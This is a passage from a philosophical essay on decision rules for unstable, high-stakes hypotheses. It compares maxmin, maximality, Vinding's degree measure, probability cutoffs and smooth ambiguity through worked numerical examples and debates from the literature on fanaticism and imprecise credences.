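In their approach, the insurer forms a series of ranges, each containing the one before. It has little confidence that the truth lies in the narrowest range and more confidence in each wider one. It then judges how much confidence the decision requires, picks the narrowest range that provides it, and applies a rule such as maxmin to that range.

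Suppose the models' estimates of an insurer's expected yearly losses range from $4 million to $10 million and average $7 million, with the most trusted estimates between $6 million and $8 million. The insurer might base its prices on $7 million if it could easily absorb a mistake, $8 million if a mistake would hurt but not ruin it, and $10 million if a mistake could bankrupt it. It doesn't have to decide which model is right or prepare for the worst estimate every time.

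In the running example, the agent could use a range for *q* of 0.48 to 0.52 when it needs only moderate confidence and 0.40 to 0.60 when it needs more. With maxmin, it would act in the first case and wait in the second. The approach explains why someone might reasonably trust a rough guess when making a small bet but not a large one. It works less well if the agent, unlike an insurer with records of past storms, can't say how confident it is in each range.

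### When a reversed decision costs little

Felli and Hazen found with treatments for throat cancer that even when a small error can easily change a decision, the agent need not lose much by choosing wrongly. In the running example, the expected difference between acting and waiting is 400(*q* − 0.4755). If the agent's estimate of *q* is wrong by at most 0.01, it can choose the wrong option only when the correct *q* is within 0.01 of the break-even value, 0.4755. The mistake then loses at most 400 × 0.01 = 4 in expected value, even though the recommendation flips at that value and the agent could eventually lose 10,000.

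Doyle's controller has the opposite problem. A slightly different model leads to a slightly different controller, and small enough errors barely worsen its performance. But when *m* passes its upper limit, the deviations grow without end, because the controller's push feeds back into the system it is meant to steady and its error recurs at every moment. An engineer who only checked whether a small change in the model altered the recommended controller would miss this danger.

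Showing that best guesses do much harm therefore takes more than finding many cases where a small change reverses the advice. The errors must also be large compared with the stakes, or their effects must accumulate. With unstable hypotheses about the far future, the errors may well be large. If an agent's *q* could be wrong by 0.10, a mistaken choice could lose up to 40 in expected value, about four times the ordinary gain from acting. If its model omits an important causal channel, the agent may think its error in *q* is small even though the real mistake lies outside its calculation.

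## Second dispute: whether the rules are themselves stable and safe from exploitation

Every rule for handling an unstable hypothesis needs inputs of its own, such as the ends of a range for *q*, a penalty or a cutoff. If a slight change in one of these inputs reverses the rule's advice, the rule has the same instability it was meant to handle. Critics also argue that some rules let an agent turn down a guaranteed gain, pay to avoid information or be manipulated by anyone with a vivid enough story.

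### A small change to the range

Suppose the agent in the running example thinks the evidence allows any *q* from 0.48 to 0.52. The expected advantage of acting over waiting is then between 1.8 and 17.8, so every function in the agent's representor favours acting. If the agent decides this range was slightly too narrow and extends it by 0.01 at each end, the expected advantage runs from −2.2 to +21.8. If new evidence instead lowers every value of *q* by 0.03, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.49 and the expected advantage runs from −10.2 to +5.8.

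The table shows what each rule recommends. Rules that need a single *q* use the middle of the range, and the last row uses a measure by Magnus Vinding, explained below.

| Rule | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Act | Act | Wait |
| Cancelling | Act | Act | Does not apply |
| Shrinkage (weight 0.2, prior at 0.50) | Act | Act | Act |
| Maximality, and Thornley's rule | Act | Either | Either |
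| Bracketing (everybody else as one beneficiary) | Act | Act | Either |
| Maxmin | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Act | Act | Wait |
| Robust control (θ = 200,000) | Act | Act | Wait |
| Smooth ambiguity (κ = 10) | Act | Act | Wait |
| Vinding's measure | Act, to degree 1 | Act, to degree 0.82 | Wait, to degree 0.28 |

Widening the range changes the recommendations of maximality and maxmin, because both depend on the lower end. Moving that end from 0.476 to 0.475 would have been enough to change them. Most of the other rules depend on the middle of the range, so their recommendations change when the whole range shifts but not when it widens. Shrinkage gives the same recommendation in all three columns, but it would also recommend waiting if the agent's prior for *q* fell to 0.47 along with the estimate.

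A small change can flip the recommendation of any of these rules, so instability alone is a poor reason to prefer one to another. Any rule that has to pick one of two options must switch somewhere between the inputs that clearly favour acting and those that clearly favour waiting. What the agent loses by being slightly on the wrong side matters more. An agent that follows its best guess switches where it thinks the options are equally good, so it loses little from a slight error. The maxmin agent in the middle column, by contrast, waits even though acting is worth 9.8 at the centre of its range. It can defend this by saying that it has no more confidence in the centre than in the ends, but that defence requires it to be confident about where the ends are.

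### One dissenting function

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding objects that under maximality, a single function can make permissible an option that is worse under all the others. Suppose 999 functions in the agent's representor put *q* at 0.90, where acting is better by 169.8, and one puts it at 0.47, where waiting is better by 2.2. Maximality permits either option. In Vinding's own example, maximality permits an agent to do nothing for a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture, even though the agent could take an action whose expected effect ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it.

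Under this rule, most evidence also leaves the agent's options unchanged, but slightly stronger evidence can abruptly change them. If *q* runs from 0.40 to 0.60, the agent may still do either after evidence that raises every value by 0.07, but must act after evidence that raises every value by 0.08. Vinding adds that people who use representors usually admit that the boundaries are vague. They can stipulate a sharp boundary that their evidence doesn't support, or leave it vague and sometimes be unable to say whether a comparison is open.

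He makes the same point about everyday choices. If strange possibilities, such as living in a simulation, make some functions disagree even that ordinary precautions prevent injuries, then maximality gives no advice about avoiding injuries. If they don't, the rule favours precautions over a short period but not over a long one, with an arbitrary cutoff date in between.

One commenter replied that a representor contains several functions only because the agent cannot say that any of them is better supported than another, so it doesn't matter that 999 are on one side. This is a good answer if representors are like that. But the vague boundaries suggest that some functions fit the evidence better than others, and an agent that can tell a plausible function from an implausible one can probably make finer distinctions too.

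### A measure of how far the range favours an option

Vinding would let one option be better than another to a degree. If one option has the higher expected value under every function, the degree is 1. Otherwise it is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range).

Waiting always yields 0 in the running example, so its range has no width. With *q* between 0.48 and 0.52, the formula gives a degree of 9.8/8, or about 1.23, which counts as 1 because acting is better under every function. With *q* between 0.47 and 0.53, the degree is 9.8/12, or about 0.82, so the small change that left maximality without a verdict only weakens the case for acting. With *q* between 0.40 and 0.60, the degree is about 0.25.

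The measure uses only the ends of each range, so one outlying function can determine which option it favours, rather than only block a comparison. Suppose the agent adds a function with *q* = 0.30 to a representor that runs from 0.48 to 0.52. The range for acting becomes −70.2 to +17.8, and the measure favours waiting to a degree of about 0.60, whereas maximality would have let the agent act. Vinding partly anticipates this weakness and suggests adding information about which functions are better supported, but leaves the details to later research.

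In the comments Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen asks what a degree of preference is supposed to be, since maximality was meant to answer the yes-or-no question of whether the agent should prefer A to B. Clifton thinks the edges of real representors are so fuzzy that people won't be able to say whether an option is better even to some degree. For example, if the lower end for acting could be anywhere from −30 to 0 and the upper end anywhere from 10 to 40, the degree could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Vinding answers that the range of cases in which nobody can tell will usually be much narrower than under maximality.

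Clifton also objects that the measure violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse how it ranks them. Vinding replies with an example. The table shows each option's expected value under four functions, first alone and then with a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under those functions.

| Option | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
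| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A is better than B to degree 0.5, but with the background added, B is better than A to degree 0.5, even though the agent's choice does not affect the background. Vinding suggests that this reversal may be acceptable, since the agent is comparing total outcomes and the background changes which functions give the best and worst totals. He also points out that it can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, but this is a weak defence because the measure is meant to give advice in exactly those cases.

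Clifton prefers to use the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences in value between two options, which the background cannot affect. But that rule can rank options in a circle. If three functions value A at 1, 1 and −2, B at −1, 2 and −1, and C always at 0, it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Cutoffs for small probabilities

Some agents try to protect themselves from Pascal's mugging by refusing to chase tiny probabilities of vast value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that this refusal is unstable in its own way. Wilkinson calls a theory fanatical if, for any certain gain and any nonzero probability, it ranks some finite gain at that probability above the certain one. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore hold that, for some small probability ε and some certain gain *v*, no finite prize at probability ε is better than *v*. Wilkinson then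 asks what they would say about certain gains smaller than *v*.

They might say that a large enough prize at probability ε does beat some smaller certain gain. Multiplying every payoff by the same number can then reverse their choice. Suppose an agent's utility for a gain of *x* is *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which never reaches 1. The agent prefers a 1% chance of 10,000 to a certain 5, because its expected utility is higher (0.0091 against 0.0050). If every payoff is quadrupled, the agent prefers the certain 20 to a 1% chance of 40,000 (0.0196 against 0.0098). Wilkinson finds this hard to defend when the payoffs are lives that each count equally.

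Or they might say that no prize at probability ε is better than even a trivial certain gain. Wilkinson then divides the probabilities between ε and 1 into tiny steps. If a bigger prize could always compensate for one step down, the agent could trade its way from certainty to ε. So there must be two neighbouring probabilities where no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. The steps can be as small as we like, so an almost imperceptible drop in probability there outweighs any increase in the prize.

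A cutoff produces a similar jump in the running example. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%. At *q* = 0.51, the favourable version has a probability of 1.02% and the unfavourable version 0.98%, so the agent counts only the gain and values acting at +111.8. At *q* = 0.49, it counts only the loss and values acting at −92.2. An agent without a cutoff would act in both cases, since acting is worth +13.8 in the first and +5.8 in the second. Few people would defend a cutoff as high as 1%, but a lower one produces the same kind of jump for less probable hypotheses with larger stakes.

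Barrett replies that the cutoff is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet some collections of sand are clearly heaps and others clearly are not. Likewise, a slight reduction never seems to make a probability negligible, although some probabilities clearly are. On this view, Wilkinson's series of tiny steps is an instance of an ancient puzzle about vague words and doesn't show that small probabilities matter. Proposed cutoffs vary. The Comte de Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet one in 144,768, and Monton one in two quadrillion.

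Barrett's reply explains why every exact cutoff seems arbitrary, but it is less useful to an agent choosing near the boundary. At *q* = 0.49, a cutoff of 0.95% leaves both versions in the calculation, so the agent acts. A cutoff of 1% removes only the gain, so it waits, and a cutoff of 1.05% removes both, so it acts. If the agent's idea of "negligible" is vague enough to cover all three cutoffs, the agent can't tell whether to act or wait.

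Wilkinson admits that fanatics are sensitive to probabilities very close to zero. He finds this less troubling because going from impossible to possible is a change in kind. But his examples contain only possible gains. When a hypothesis could bring either a vast gain or a vast loss, a fanatic also has to know the balance between them more precisely as the stakes grow, even if the hypothesis is quite probable. Accepting fanaticism therefore doesn't make unstable hypotheses easier to handle.

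Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an implausible implication. In their example, a devil meets someone who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. He offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night. To avoid endorsing the whole series of trades, a theory must either reject a trade that vastly improves the prize for a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

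*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reaches a similarly uncomfortable result about two related arguments. One relies on the principle that adding the same distant events to both options should not change their ranking. Russell shows that this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, and he describes all the remaining consistent views as very strange. Vinding's measure violates a principle of the same kind. But Russell's proof needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, so it does not excuse the failure of Vinding's measure, which occurs with four functions.

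### Turning down a certain gain

A rule can be stable and still serve an agent badly over a series of choices. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows it will be offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

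An agent with a single credence always takes at least one bet, since A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Now suppose the agent's credence in rain spans 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality permits the agent to refuse A and then to refuse B, so it can end up with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed $5.

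The same can happen in the running example if the agent has separate chances to act and to oppose. Each is worth between −30.2 and +49.8 when *q* is between 0.40 and 0.60. If the agent does both, the extreme stakes offset each other, so the pair is worth 19.6 whatever *q* is. An agent that judges each chance by itself may decline them one after the other.

A trader could also profit from such an agent. If the agent already held both of Elga's bets, the trader could charge it $1 to cancel each one. Maximality would permit the agent to accept both offers, though it would not require this, and the agent would then have paid $2 to give up a certain $5.

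Elga considers several ways to block the result. The agent might narrow its range after refusing A, as if it had become confident of rain, but choosing a bet provides no evidence about the weather. The agent might plan to take B if it refuses A. Elga replies that B's payoffs are the same whether or not the agent refused A, so if it cares only about money, its plan gives it no reason to choose differently. Or the agent might judge each bet by the middle of its range, but then it would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is as precise as the single credence it refused to adopt. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact credences.

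Other philosophers disagree. Isaac Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, and thought it too rigid to demand that every choice fit the same probability function. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also rejects Elga's conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

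The best reply to Elga is probably that an agent should compare whole plans before it starts. Taking both bets beats refusing both under every function, so maximality itself rules out the plan to refuse both. The agent then has to keep to its plan when the second offer arrives, even if it no longer sees a benefit in doing so. Elga thinks this turns a plan into something like a superstition. But an agent that keeps its plans ends up with more money than one that doesn't, which seems a good reason to become such an agent if possible.

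Elga later corrected two of his claims in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He accepts that a maxmin agent escapes the argument if it looks ahead. Such an agent sees that after taking A it would also take B, because B would turn a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If it refused A, it would refuse B as well and get nothing, so it takes both. Elga also accepts Sarah Moss's proof that an agent using the midpoints of its ranges may bet in ways that no single credence could explain. Vinding's measure has the same fault, because it can favour one option over another and then reverse that preference once both come with the same background, which no single probability function could do.

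### Changing plans and paying not to learn

Maxmin agents have a different problem, which is that new information can make them abandon their plans. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If the prize is $90, a maxmin agent values a bet on "black or yellow" at $60 and a bet on "red or yellow" at $30, so it plans to take the first. Before the agent chooses, someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Red now has a chance of at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so the agent switches to "red or yellow".

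If the ball is yellow, both bets win. So an agent that knows it will hear the announcement can foresee that it will effectively hold the bet it valued at only $30. It would pay nearly $30 for the announcer not to make the announcement.

Learning the answer to a question can also widen an agent's range of credences, whatever the answer is. Statisticians call this dilation. Take the earlier case in which the favourable version holds if the effect of bed nets on population, whether a rise or a fall, is good. The agent's credence that nets raise the population is still exactly one half, but its credence that a larger population is good now runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and it treats the two questions as independent. Then *q* is exactly 0.50 under every credence function, because the two halves of the calculation offset each other. Acting is worth +9.8, so the agent should act under both maximality and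 maxmin.

Now suppose a study will settle whether nets raise or lower the population. If they raise it, *q* equals the agent's credence that a larger population is good, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9; if they lower it, *q* equals one minus that credence, which has the same range. Either way, the expected difference between acting and waiting goes from +9.8 to anything between −150.2 and +169.8. A maxmin agent will therefore wait after reading the study and get 0, so it should give up as much as 9.8 to avoid reading it. But the agent would also give up a good deal to learn which version was correct, so maxmin makes some research look harmful and other research very valuable.

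The agent's exact 0.50 came from its ignorance about population growth. The study removes that ignorance and leaves a harder question about value, so it is unsurprising that the agent's beliefs become vaguer. But it is strange that the agent pays to avoid free evidence. An agent with a single credence never does this in such cases, because at worst it can ignore what it learns.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use results like these against the view that Ellsberg's subjects choose rationally. They argue that this view leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this behaviour reflects basic trade-offs that naturally arise when probabilities are unknown.

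The urn shows one such trade-off. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent can keep to its plan or choose whichever bet now looks best. It can do both only if it gives up its preference for known probabilities. An agent that can commit, before reading the study, to acting whatever the study finds also has no reason to avoid reading it, since that plan is worth 9.8 under every function. As with Elga's bets, much of the damage comes from being unable to keep to a plan. Siniscalchi's reply is therefore more persuasive for agents that can commit than for those that can't.

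### Agents that anyone can persuade

An agent that acts on its best guess takes at least one of Elga's bets and never pays to avoid free evidence. Its weakness is that it must assign a probability to every story. Suppose it gives any coherent new story a probability of at least one in a billion. A stranger can then lower the expected value of acting by at least 100 just by saying that acting will cause a loss of 100 billion. Hiller and Hasan would have the agent look for an equally likely story that favors acting, but with stakes this high, it must compare the two probabilities very precisely.

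Agents that consider a range can be even easier to persuade. Suppose an agent's initial range for *q* is 0.48 to 0.52, and somebody tells it a story that makes *q* = 0.30 seem just plausible enough to include. Somebody else then tells an equally plausible story in which *q* is 0.70. An agent that uses its best guess gives each story a weight of 5%.

| Rule | After the first story | After both stories |
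|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Act (+5.8) | Act (+9.8) |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Maxmin | Wait (−70.2) | Wait (−70.2) |
| Vinding's measure | Wait, to degree 0.60 | Act, to degree 0.12 |

The first story would change the best guess only if the agent gave it a weight of more than about 12%, and the second story cancels its effect. Under maxmin, a story has its full effect once the agent admits it to the set, and no opposing story can cancel it. The agent therefore has to be strict about which stories it admits, and a manipulator will concentrate on getting stories admitted.

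An agent who follows maximality is harder to manipulate into a particular act, since one frightening story only makes both options permissible. Vinding suspects that this gives people a reason to make more extreme threats. If a threat works only when every function favours giving in, someone who can choose its size will make it larger or spend more to show that it is real. He grants that it may also deter people who can make only weak threats.

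### Whether a smooth rule escapes

Under the smooth ambiguity rule, the value of an option changes gradually as the agent's range changes. But the agent still has to act or wait, so its choice switches at a point determined by the parameter κ. The table assumes a range centred on 0.50, with equal weight on its two ends.

| κ | Range at which the agent switches from acting to waiting |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (maxmin) | 0.4755 to 0.5245 |
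| 10 | 0.459 to 0.541 |
| 100 | 0.388 to 0.612 |
| Infinite (best guess) | Never |

This still improves on maxmin in one respect. Adding a function to the set with a tiny weight hardly changes the value of acting, whereas under maxmin it could lower that value by any amount. A storyteller therefore has little effect unless the agent gives the story some credence. But the agent must supply exact weights and a value for κ, and it has no evidence about what κ should be.

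Vinding's measure also switches its recommendation, but at a different point. When waiting always yields 0, the measure favours acting whenever the midpoint of the range is above 0.4755, just as a best guess at the midpoint would. The measure also gives the degree to which it favours an option, which Vinding would use to decide how much to stake on that option and how urgently to look for more evidence. This is useful to a donor who can divide a budget, but someone who must accept or refuse a single offer gets the same answer as from the midpoint.

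Smoothness also does not remove the incentive to stay ignorant. Suppose that, in the study of bed nets, the agent gives equal weight to credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that a larger population is good. Before the study, acting is worth +9.8 under both functions, so the agent makes no deduction. After it, with κ at 100, acting is worth about −85, so the agent waits and gets 0. It too should therefore give up as much as 9.8 in value to avoid the study. This incentive disappears only when κ is above about 1,300. By then the agent deducts only about 0.6 from the value of acting when *q* runs from 0.40 to 0.60, so it is barely more cautious than an agent that follows its best guess.
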